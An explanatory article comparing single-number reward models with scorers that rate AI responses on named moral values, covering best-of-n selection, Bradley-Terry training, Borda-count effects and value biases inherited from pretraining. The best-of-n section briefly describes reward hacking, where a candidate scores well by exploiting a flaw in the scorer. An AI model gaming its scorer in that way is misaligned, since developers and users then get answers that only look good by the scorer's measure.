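# Choosing between AI responses: scores on named values compared with a single learned reward

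## Picking one answer out of several by scoring them

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. It chooses each word partly at random, so it can give many different answers to the same prompt, some better than others. Developers often generate several answers, called candidate responses, score them with a second model, and keep one.

The second model can be a standard reward model or a value-attribute scorer. The reward model, trained on records of people comparing answers, gives each candidate a single number; a higher number means that people are more likely to prefer that answer. The scorer rates each candidate separately on several named values, such as care, duty and fairness, and a further rule uses those ratings to choose an answer. Both methods give the user one answer, but they may choose different ones.

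Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that her business plan is bad, when she is about to put her savings into it. The model writes three candidate responses. Response A is kind and evasive, and suggests praising her courage, wishing her luck and keeping the doubts private. Response B is blunt and dutiful. It says that friends owe each other the truth, and that the user should go through the plan's faults one by one before she signs anything. Response C is a compromise. It suggests asking her what sort of feedback she wants, then gently raising the most serious problem and offering to help fix it. Sensible people would disagree about which response to send.

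### Best-of-n

The simplest way to choose is best-of-n, which generates n responses, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. In the notation of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the language model draws responses y₁ to yₙ independently for a prompt x, and the reward model computes a real number r(x, y) for each. The procedure changes neither model. In the example n is 3, but experiments usually use more, though each extra candidate adds computing time. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 16 candidates per prompt, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used up to 32.

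Generating several candidates is useful because it raises the chance that at least one is correct. If each candidate has a probability p of being correct, and the candidates are independent, then at least one of n is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time, which has a 97% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten tries. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 99.5% chance in fifty tries. The final answer will be this accurate only if the scorer picks a correct candidate whenever there is one.

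Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that generating candidates and recognising the best one are distinct problems. Selection can fail because the model never wrote a good answer or because a biased scorer passed over one. Drawing more candidates can make the result worse, because it raises the chance that one of them scores well only by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, a problem known as reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns of this risk, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says scorer errors start to dominate at somewhere around 64 to 256 candidates.

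The arithmetic also depends on "correct" having a definite meaning. It does for a sum, or for a computer program that must pass a set of tests. The question about the friend has no answer key, so the scorer has to stand in for somebody's judgement, and which answer wins can depend on whose judgement that is.

### Where developers use the scores

Scoring is most visible when it happens at answer time. The user waits a little longer while the system writes several responses and ranks them, but the language model does not change. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, counts this among the "training-free" uses of reward models, which are suitable when retraining would be too expensive or impossible.

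Developers also use scores to filter training data. They generate many responses, discard the low-scoring ones and train a model on the rest. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025), several models answered the same questions about images and scored the answers as a panel. An answer needed a score of at least 0.85 to be used as a good example in the new training set.

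The third use is as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (the RLHF of Frick and colleagues' title), the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm uses the score directly, so nobody has to pick a winner. Scoring errors matter more in training than at answer time, because an error repeated over thousands of training examples can affect every answer the model gives afterwards, while a bad score at answer time spoils only one.

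### The scorer and the rule

Best-of-n has two parts that are easily confused. A scorer gives each response one or more scores, and a rule uses those scores to choose a response. Together they make up a selector, and either can change without the other.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a procedure that generates candidates in small batches and stops as soon as the best one so far clears a threshold. If none does, the system can decline to answer. For the friend's business plan, the usual rule would compare A, B and C and always send one of them. With the same scorer, the threshold rule might send A before the model had written C, or it might send nothing.

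Some scorers can only compare two responses, not rate one alone. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the selection procedure shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares the winner of each comparison with the next candidate, so n candidates need n − 1 comparisons.

When each response has one score, the usual choice is the response with the highest. When each has several scores, there may be no overall highest. If A scores higher on care and B on duty, choosing between them requires another rule. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates scoring from choosing. A language model scores every response on every value, and an "alignment function" then picks the response whose scores are closest to a target profile, which lists the level of each value that a particular user wants. Six moral values with seven possible levels each give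 7⁶, or 117,649, different profiles. The same set of scores can be used with all of them, so two users with opposite priorities can receive different answers from the same scorer.

A standard reward model offers no such place to intervene. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, usually with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. When those people chose between a kind answer and a candid one, they weighed the two qualities against each other, and the model's single score reflects the combined result. If the model ranks answer A above answer B, a user cannot tell from the scores alone whether it failed to detect B's honesty or gave kindness more weight. Separate ratings at least let a user look for the fault in the scorer or in the rule, though the ratings may be wrong.

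### Several values at once

Value pluralism is the view that there are many moral values, which do not all reduce to one. Monism holds that there is a single ultimate value, such as happiness, and that friendship or honesty matter only as far as they contribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism from relativism, since a pluralist need not think that all value systems are equally true. One argument for pluralism is that a person who rightly decides to be honest may still regret the hurt it causes, which would be strange if the two options were just larger and smaller amounts of the same thing. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, gives the example of lying to protect a friend's feelings. The friend's well-being is a valid reason to lie, even though honesty is a valid reason not to. The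 question about the business plan involves the same kind of conflict.

Pluralists, for their part, have to explain how values that differ in kind can be compared at all. A selector has to return one answer even though philosophers have not settled this question. Using a single reward therefore does not make a developer a monist, since a developer who believes in a dozen separate values still needs a ranking.

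A value-attribute scorer also needs a list of values to score. One common list comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped to develop and which *Religion and Morality* calls "avowedly pluralistic". The theory describes the concerns that people across cultures treat as moral, without ruling on whether they are right to do so. It began with five foundations. Liberty came later, and *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* mentions honour and ownership as further candidates. Adams and colleagues use six, which they take from *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), a collection of chatbot replies that paid workers labelled by the moral rules at stake. The workers followed short working definitions, which come down to what a person wants:

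| Foundation | What the person wants | A rule that belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Others to be safe, healthy and happy | It's wrong to celebrate when someone is hurt |
| Fairness | Equal or equitable treatment | Parents should not have a favourite child |
| Liberty | People to be free to make their own decisions | It is bad to stop people from voting |
| Loyalty | Unity, and members who keep their promises to the group | You shouldn't flake on your friends |
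| Authority | Respect for social roles, duties, privacy and order | You should respect your teachers |
| Sanctity | People and things to be clean, pure and innocent | You shouldn't do drugs |

These labels do not always match everyday usage. Honesty, for instance, has no foundation of its own. In the qualifying test for workers on *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, the right category for "Lying is wrong" was loyalty, and a rule against sharing medical information without permission went under authority. Response B's insistence on the truth would therefore probably count as loyalty, although most readers would call it honesty or duty.

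The other vocabulary divides moral considerations into values, rights and duties. Sorensen and colleagues define values as the goods or ideals that people pursue, such as well-being or justice. Rights are claims that a person has against others or against society. Duties are obligations that a person owes to others, whether or not they feel like meeting them. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties at stake in 31,000 everyday situations. They then trained a model called Kaleido on these lists to judge how such considerations bear on a situation.

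The two vocabularies do not match exactly. "Care" and "fairness" each name one value, whereas "duty" usually names a kind of consideration with many instances. Sorensen's dataset, for example, contains about 97,700 mentions of values but only 4,200 distinct ones, so each value appears about 23 times on average. It contains 71,600 mentions of duties and 12,800 distinct ones, an average of fewer than six mentions each. Duties in a single situation can also conflict. When a driver honks ten times after another car cuts in, Kaleido lists a duty to express displeasure, which supports the honking, and a duty to be a considerate driver, which opposes it.

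A score for "duty" therefore means little until someone specifies the duty. The user with the worried conscience may have a duty to warn the friend and also a duty to stand by her, and B does better on the first than on the second. In the example, duty means being honest with a friend who is about to risk her money. Even the name of a single value can be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "well-being" can cover a group of different goods. Similarly, the working definition of care covers both safety and happiness. Response A protects the friend's happiness this week, while B may protect her savings.

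### What to ask of a selector

A standard reward model is usually judged by whether it picks the response that people preferred. A value-attribute scorer with a target profile is judged by whether it picks the response that best fits one person's values, so response B could be right for one user and response C for another.

A scoring method should choose consistently. Listing B before A, or wording the user's question slightly differently, doesn't make the business plan any better or worse, so the choice should stay the same.

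A selector's scores are calibrated if they match how people actually judge the responses. When a calibrated selector gives a 70% chance that people will prefer one answer to another, they prefer it about seven times in ten. Likewise, the responses it rates high for care are ones that people find very caring. Plain best-of-n doesn't need calibration, because it uses only the order of the scores, but a cutoff of 0.85 does, and so does a rule that measures how far each response is from a target.

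## The standard reward model and its single number

To train a standard reward model, a developer has a language model write two responses to a prompt and asks a person which is better. Each training record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the person's reasons for the choice.

The reward model starts as an ordinary language model, whose last layer turns its internal representation of a text into a probability for each possible next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes removing that layer and training the model to output one number for a prompt and a response.

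The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises a response's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 5 to more than 99%.

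Training fits these probabilities to the recorded choices. For each pair, the training program calculates the probability the model currently gives to the person's actual choice. The loss, a measure of error, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out. A probability of 88% gives a loss of about 0.13, while 12% gives about 2.1. The program then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the average loss, which raises the rewards of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. After many thousands of pairs, the model can also score responses that nobody has compared.

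### Why one reward alone means nothing

The formula contains only the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to both leaves the probability and the loss unchanged, so training cannot determine where zero should be. The InstructGPT developers chose a zero by convention, shifting all the scores so that answers written by their human labellers averaged 0. The added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. A reward of 3 for advice about a business plan and 2 for a soup recipe therefore doesn't mean that the advice is better.

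The levels vary widely in practice. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the same question and the same very large set of one-word answers. One model from the developer Skywork gave an average reward of −30.4, while the next version, the same size and built on the same language model, averaged −9.3. A cutoff that suited one would be useless for the other. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also criticizes the scores for ranking responses without providing a trustworthy threshold for accepting one. Even perfect calibration of the gaps between scores would not help, because the level would still be arbitrary.

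### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose a hundred raters compare the kind response A with the blunt response B to the question about the friend's business plan. Seventy put care first and choose A, and thirty put duty first and choose B. Writing d for r(A) − r(B), and P(d) for the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A, the average loss is

−0.7 ln P(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − P(d))

The slope of the loss is P(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the observed 70%, at d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

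The gap between the two rewards reflects how the vote split, but best-of-n looks only at which reward is higher and sends A to everyone, including users who would have sided with the thirty. It would do the same after a vote of 51 to 49, where the gap is 0.04, or 99 to 1, where it is 4.6. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that a rule that always returns the top answer cannot express a lack of consensus. A selector could instead use the gap to set the probability of each answer, sending A 70% of the time, though users might reasonably object to moral advice chosen at random.

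When a language model is trained on the reward, the minority answer becomes rarer as the developer pushes harder towards high rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for an ideally trained model. Its odds of writing A rather than B are the original odds multiplied by e^(βd), where β is how hard the developer pushes and d is A's reward minus B's. If the model was equally likely to write either and d is 0.85, it writes A 70% of the time when β = 1 and nearly 99% when β = 5.

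The gap also doesn't show why the vote split. It would be 0.85 if seventy people were certain of A and thirty, who wanted something different, were certain of B. It would also be 0.85 if all hundred had the same weak preference for A and each had a 70% chance of picking it.

Real training often loses the split even earlier. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Raters disagreed more than slightly about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Developers commonly merge such judgements by majority vote, which turns a 70 to 30 split into a win for A. But even when the researchers trained Bradley-Terry models on every individual judgement, the score gaps on disputed pairs resembled those on pairs where everyone agreed. A real model may therefore not learn the 0.85 gap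 that the mathematics predicts for an ideal one. Most of the disagreements were about things like length, complexity and how to read a vague prompt, so moral conflicts like the one between A and B may be much rarer.

### A reward model as a voting system

With only two responses, the one more people chose gets the higher reward, but this may not hold with three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training on a mixed group of raters ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

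Suppose the compromise, response C, is included again, and sixty raters rank the responses A, C, B while forty rank them C, B, A. Every pair comes up equally often. The last column gives the rewards that minimise the loss, with A's reward set to 0.

| Response | Raters who prefer it to each rival | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 | 0 |
| B (blunt) | 40% over A, none over C | 0.20 | −1.24 |
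| C (compromise) | 40% over A, all over B | 0.70 | 0.31 |

Best-of-n selects C, although 60% of the raters think A is best. The fitted rewards imply that 58% of people prefer C to A, but only 40% do. The model gets this pair wrong because it must fit all three comparisons with one number per response. Every rater prefers C to B, which raises C's reward, and that same reward is used to compare C with A.

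When the loss is at its minimum, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, since otherwise raising or lowering its reward would reduce the loss. For example, the model predicts that A beats C 42% of the time and B 78% of the time, which averages to the observed 60%. A higher reward means a higher predicted average, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

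Whether C should win is debatable. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and an answer that nobody hates has clear appeal for a chatbot with millions of users. But critics have traditionally said that the rule rewards blandness.

The standard reward model also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This spares the majority a small annoyance but may leave the minority unable to afford college. Adding up benefits would reverse the decision, but the researchers warn that it would also give influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

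Borda counts have two further weaknesses, both visible in the example. Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty who favour A pretend to like C least, C's count drops to 0.40 and A wins. Adding a near-copy of a response can also change the winner. If raters split 70 to 30 between the same two rankings, A wins with 0.70 to C's 0.65. Adding a paraphrase of B raises C's count to 0.77, because C now beats two weak rivals instead of one, and C overtakes A even though no rater has changed their mind. Language models produce paraphrases very often, and Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours.

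The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give any response any reward. The rule depends on how developers collect and process the labels. Merging them by majority vote produces the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response defeats and would pick A in the table. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training also follows the majority preference when a single rater labels each comparison. A real model cannot set each reward freely, because the same parameters produce them all. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank a response above one that every rater prefers to it.

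Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured how one number performs when it has to cover two goals. They trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer to 4% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful responses to ordinary questions. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices recognised helpful responses 73% of the time but preferred the harmful answer to 52% of jailbreaks. For a model trained on both, the figures were 68% and 25% respectively. The 25% rate resulted from the mixture of data and the implicit voting rule, without anyone having decided it was acceptable.

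### Values that nobody named

That dataset's developers at least knew which two goals they were mixing. Most reward models come with no list of values, yet they consistently rank some values above others.

To find these rankings, Christian and colleagues used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of their ten models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. A token is a word or part of a word, and each vocabulary had between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Google's language model Gemma rewarded versions of "love" most highly, while the one built on Meta's Llama rewarded "freedom" most highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based one gave its lowest scores mostly to scraps of computer code.

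The researchers then had the models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had already ranked by comparing pairs. Two reward models typically agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs, but a model and the human ranking agreed on only about 65%, where chance would give 50%. The website's visitors were not a representative sample, but some differences were too large to be explained by taste. "Black people" ranked about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. The researchers suspect that training against harmful content led the models to give lower scores to the names of groups that often appear in it.

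The wording of the question also affected the scores. Asking for the worst thing ever didn't simply reverse the ranking, because evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions. Nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones when asked for the best thing, while five distinguished more sharply among negative words when asked for the worst. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may be less able to tell bad answers apart because raters are usually told to pick the better response and never the worse.

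The same group followed up the contrast between "love" and "freedom" in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They asked the same ten models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The models scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad concerns, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals (words such as "success" and "skills"), and communion covers relationships ("friends" and "love").

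On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, as it should if the models were responding to the words' meaning. The difference was moderate and relative. An average Llama-based model still had more communion words than agency words among its ten highest-ranked answers, but two or three were agency words, while the Gemma-based models had none. The models also differed on some moral foundations. On questions about the best thing, Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words for care, loyalty and sanctity, and Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words for authority and fairness. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on questions about the worst thing.

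To find the source, the researchers tested the language models that developers build reward models from. They measured how likely small versions of Gemma and Llama were to produce each word as an answer, and found the same split. It was already present in versions trained only to predict text, and not yet to follow instructions. When the researchers compared larger models from both families, Llama leaned towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love" in all 21 pairings.

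They also trained reward models, using the same comparisons and settings for both families. The gap between the families narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then held steady. About 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but the same number did not close the gap between either family and models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned even further towards communion. A pair of models from another developer still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that developer had used a method designed to preserve features of the original language model.

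This is good evidence that the choice of language model affects a reward model's values, since the controlled runs changed little else. It is weaker evidence about which advice a reward model would pick for the worried user, because nearly all the tests used one-word answers to an unusual question. A reward model that gives the word "freedom" a high score may not favor freedom in a paragraph about someone's savings.

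Studies that use fuller questions also find leanings that no one named. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups in US opinion surveys. The rewards consistently matched some groups' opinions better than others', and most closely matched those of people from the American South who had less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt did not reliably correct this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred stereotyped statements about gender and occupation. A model's rank on the standard benchmark did not predict its gender or occupation bias.

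### The case for a single number

However, a standard reward model takes little compute to run. It reads a response once and outputs a score without generating any text. A judge that writes a critique first must write one for every candidate, and a scorer that queries a model once per value must query it six times per response to score six values.

The reward model also learns from what people chose, which may be better information than what they say they value. Halpern and colleagues note that people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at specifying it. A rater can see that response C handles the friend well without being able to write down the rule it follows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise describes reward models as valuable because they learn from signals that are hard to specify. The number can reflect tone, timing, length, or whether the answer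 addresses what the user was really worried about. If raters reward honesty, which is not one of the six moral foundations, a reward model can learn to reward it too.

Developers sometimes defend the single reward with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising a single quantity, called utility. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training from human feedback, says developers rely on this theorem but that essentially none of its conditions hold. People's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular. A group's preferences can be circular even when each member's are consistent. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B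 to C, and C to A. Bradley-Terry training gives all three responses the same reward, as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

The practical defence is stronger, but the test results are mixed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists scores for two DeepSeek models of equal size, one that outputs a single number and one that writes critiques. The single-number model scored higher on both parts of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, 68% to 65% on human preferences and 67% to 60% on correctness. The critique-writing model scored higher on the two other benchmarks, 87% to 82% and 69% to 58%.

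Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that a single opaque score is the wrong design for questions without a checkable answer. In their system, a general-purpose language model identifies how two responses differ, writes a weighted list of criteria for that pair, and compares the responses on each criterion. The system outperformed single-number models on four benchmarks. It still combines the results into a weighted average, but a developer can read the criteria and weights, and can edit the written guidelines if the system gives too much weight to tact, for example. Changing the balance in a standard reward model usually requires collecting new comparisons and retraining it.

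## How a response gets a score on a named value

Some value-attribute scorers are small models trained for this one job, and others are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. Scorers also differ in what they measure. A rating of 0.9 for fairness can mean that a response strongly favours fairness, or only that it discusses fairness at length.

### Presence, relevance, valence and intensity

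Suppose a user asks whether to share an inheritance equally with a brother who never visited their mother. One candidate response argues for four paragraphs that fairness is a childish idea and that the user should keep whatever the law allows. The other reads, in full, "Split it in half."

Fairness has high relevance for both answers because it matters to the question itself. Presence is how much a value features in the text. It is high for the long answer and low for the short one, which never mentions fairness. Valence is whether an answer supports or opposes the value. The short answer supports fairness, while the long one opposes it. Intensity is how strong that support or opposition is, and the long answer's four paragraphs of contempt are strong opposition. A selector that mistook presence for support would show the long answer to the users who care most about fairness, even though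 it attacks fairness.

Some recent scoring prompts allow this mistake. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), a study of AI-written debates, has a language model rate each value from 0 to 1 by how clearly an argument expresses or implies it, and the scale has no score for opposition. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 6 for how far a text reflects a value, and counts support as reflecting it. The attack on fairness would belong at the bottom of that scale, along with texts unrelated to fairness, such as a soup recipe. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a model instead lists the one to five most important principles that a text's author endorses and copies a short passage as evidence for each. Views that the author only mentions, quotes or fully rejects do not count.

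Other prompts also measure opposition to a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses five labels, from "strongly opposes" through "neutral" to "strongly aligns", so one scale records both direction and strength. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ask the language model GPT-4o to rate how closely a response complies with each value (1 to 6) and whether it criticises or defends that value (−2 to +2). They compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of a second language model and three students. The correlation between each pair of raters was between 0.735 and 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement, so GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other.

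Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, ran several scorers on the same AI-written answers. They did not average scores for the presence of a value with scores for support of it, because a text that criticises a value has a high presence score and a negative support score. In earlier work on Reddit posts, described in *Whose Values?* (2025), researchers also trained models to classify separately whether a value was present and whether the post supported or opposed it.

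A response can also name a value without acting on it. The prompt in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* gives the example of a text that claims to support benevolence. Such a text gets no credit for the claim unless it recommends caring for or helping particular people. This rule matters especially in best-of-n, which selects for whatever raises the score, because a candidate could otherwise win on fairness by repeating the word "fair".

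### Kaleido: probabilities as scores

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built Kaleido, the model that judged the ten honks, from GPT-4's lists of the values, rights and duties relevant to 31,000 situations. They selected the situations from 1.3 million that people had typed into the demo of Delphi, an AI system for moral judgements. GPT-4 explained each item on its lists in one to three sentences and labelled whether it supported the action, opposed it, or could do either depending on the context. For the gift of a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf, GPT-4 wrote that generosity supported the gift, empathy opposed it, and inclusivity could do either. The dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries and cost about $1,044 to generate.

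Three crowdworkers checked each entry in a tenth of the data. All three approved of the value, right or duty in 91% of cases and accepted the valence label in 87%.

The researchers then trained Flan-T5, a language model from Google, on four tasks:

| Task | Question | Answer for "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings" |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | What should a person consider here? | Honesty; the friend's well-being |
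| Relevance | Does this value bear on the action? | Honesty: yes. Economic well-being: no |
| Valence | Does the value support the action, oppose it, or could it do either? | Honesty opposes; the friend's well-being supports |
| Explanation | How does the value relate to the action? | Someone who values honesty may prefer the truth even if it hurts |

A developer who already has a list of values needs only the relevance and valence tasks. Kaleido's scores are the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Relevance is the probability of "yes" rather than "no", and valence is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1. The code page for *Value Kaleidoscope* shows the output for "Biking to work instead of driving", which includes these rows:

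| Consideration | Relevant | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and fitness | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Convenience | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Right to decide how to travel | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Duty to obey traffic laws | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

Small changes in the situation can change the scores. For "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido rates consent as relevant but able to support or oppose the kiss. Adding that Marco doesn't agree makes consent count against the kiss. Adding that he is sick makes health relevant, and it also counts against the kiss. Sorensen and colleagues also combine relevance and valence into an overall verdict on an action, which is one way to turn many scores into a decision.

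A valence probability measures how certain the model is that an action supports a value, not how strongly the action supports it. The same code page gives a probability above 0.999 that "Do a pushup" supports health. One pushup barely affects health, yet it scores as high as cycling to work every day. Similarly, a response that mentions a friend's feelings in passing could score as high for care as one that attends to them throughout.

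The relevance score has a different weakness, which comes from its training data. The "yes" examples were values that GPT-4 had listed for a situation, and the "no" examples were values it had listed for other situations. Kaleido therefore learned to predict whether GPT-4 would mention a value, which is only weakly related to how many people consider the value relevant.

For valence, crowdworkers judged the labels for about 700 values, rights and duties. They called 92.0% of the 3-billion-parameter Kaleido's labels correct, compared with 93.1% of GPT-4's and 72.3% of those from the smallest Kaleido, which has 60 million parameters. The 3-billion-parameter result is good for a small model, but the workers only had to approve a label, which is easier than choosing one. On the full test set, that model's label matched GPT-4's only 80.8% of the time. Since workers rejected few labels from either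 model, they probably accepted two different labels for some of the same cases.

Kaleido's explanations are of limited use for checking a score because the model writes them as a separate task. Even a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model reached the score that way. For "Gambling with my boss", it labelled loyalty as opposing the action, but its explanation was that gambling with a boss may show loyalty if it is occasional or harmless. Such mismatches may be rare, since the workers approved of 92.6% of explanations.

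Kaleido is an early model that its developers intended only for research. They trained it on one-line descriptions of actions, such as "Do a pushup". To use it as a selector, Adams and colleagues joined the user's question and a candidate response into a single text and asked Kaleido for the valence of each moral foundation. A chatbot response can be several paragraphs long, so this input can be very different from the text Kaleido was trained on.

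In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Kaleido to name the values in AI-written text and a newer model, ValueLlama, to do the scoring. Other recent studies, including the one that had GPT-4o give two ratings per value, use a general-purpose model instead of training a scorer.

### ValueLlama: one statement at a time

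A long response can support a value in one sentence and oppose it in the next. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by splitting the text before scoring it. Software cuts the text into chunks of about 250 tokens, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites each chunk as a list of short statements. Each statement should make sense on its own and express one of the writer's value-laden views. Response B to the question about the friend's business plan might become "Friends owe each other the truth" and "It is important to examine a plan's faults before signing".

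ValueLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then judges each statement against each value. If the probability of relevance is above 0.5, and the most likely valence is support or opposition, the score is

score = P(support) − P(oppose)

which runs from −1 to 1. If the value is irrelevant, or the most likely valence is "either", the score stays blank. The score for the whole text is the average over the statements that have one.

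Suppose a response yields four statements, and their scores for duty are 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and a blank. The average of the three numbers is 0.4. A response with a single statement scoring 0.4 gets the same result, although it contains no statement against duty. The average also doesn't reflect how many statements concern the value, so one remark about duty can count as much as a page. Ye and colleagues designed the method to profile a person or a language model from many texts, where these distortions tend to even out, but a single candidate response may contain only a few statements.

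They trained ValueLlama on ValuePrism and on ValueBench, a collection of about 2,000 items from 44 psychological questionnaires. A typical questionnaire item is a sentence such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities", which a person agrees or disagrees with. The researchers held back 50 values and their 200 items for a test, and gave three models the same prompt:

| Model | Relevance accuracy | Valence accuracy |
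|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| ValueLlama | 90.0% | 91.5% |

ValueLlama did best on both measures, but the test was narrow. Of the 200 items, 146 supported their value and 54 opposed it, so a model that always answered "supports" would score 73% on valence. ValueLlama beat GPT-4 Turbo on valence by only eight items. Part of ValueLlama's training data also came from the same collection of questionnaires as the test items, while Kaleido was trained on descriptions of actions. And no item had "either" as its correct answer, the label that would often fit a balanced reply like response C.

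Splitting the text can add errors. Four graduate students with training in psychology checked 88 statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from blog posts. On average, they judged that 90% of the statements expressed a value and described the author accurately, that 88% made sense without the surrounding text, and that the model had captured about 94% of what it should have. But a personal blog is full of the writer's feelings and opinions, and a chatbot's advice may contain fewer.

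In 2026, Chetvergov and colleagues used ValueLlama as their main scorer on answers that language models had written to moral and practical dilemmas. It scored only 53% of the answers on at least one value, whereas classifiers that checked whether a value was present found one in about 97%. A careful scorer should leave some answers blank, since an answer can discuss a value without taking a side. But a selector needs a rule for blanks, and entering them as zero would treat missing measurements as neutral ones. The researchers kept the blanks as missing.

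### A prompted model that scores the candidates side by side

Adams and colleagues wrote a prompt that any general-purpose language model can follow, rather than training a scorer, and ran it once for each value. To score care, the model receives the user's question, all the candidate responses and a definition of care. On the prompt's scale, 0 is a strong lack of care, 50 is neutral and 100 is a perfect demonstration of care. For each response, the model writes one sentence of reasoning and then a score, in a fixed format that software enforces. Dividing by 100 puts the scores on the same scale as the target profile.

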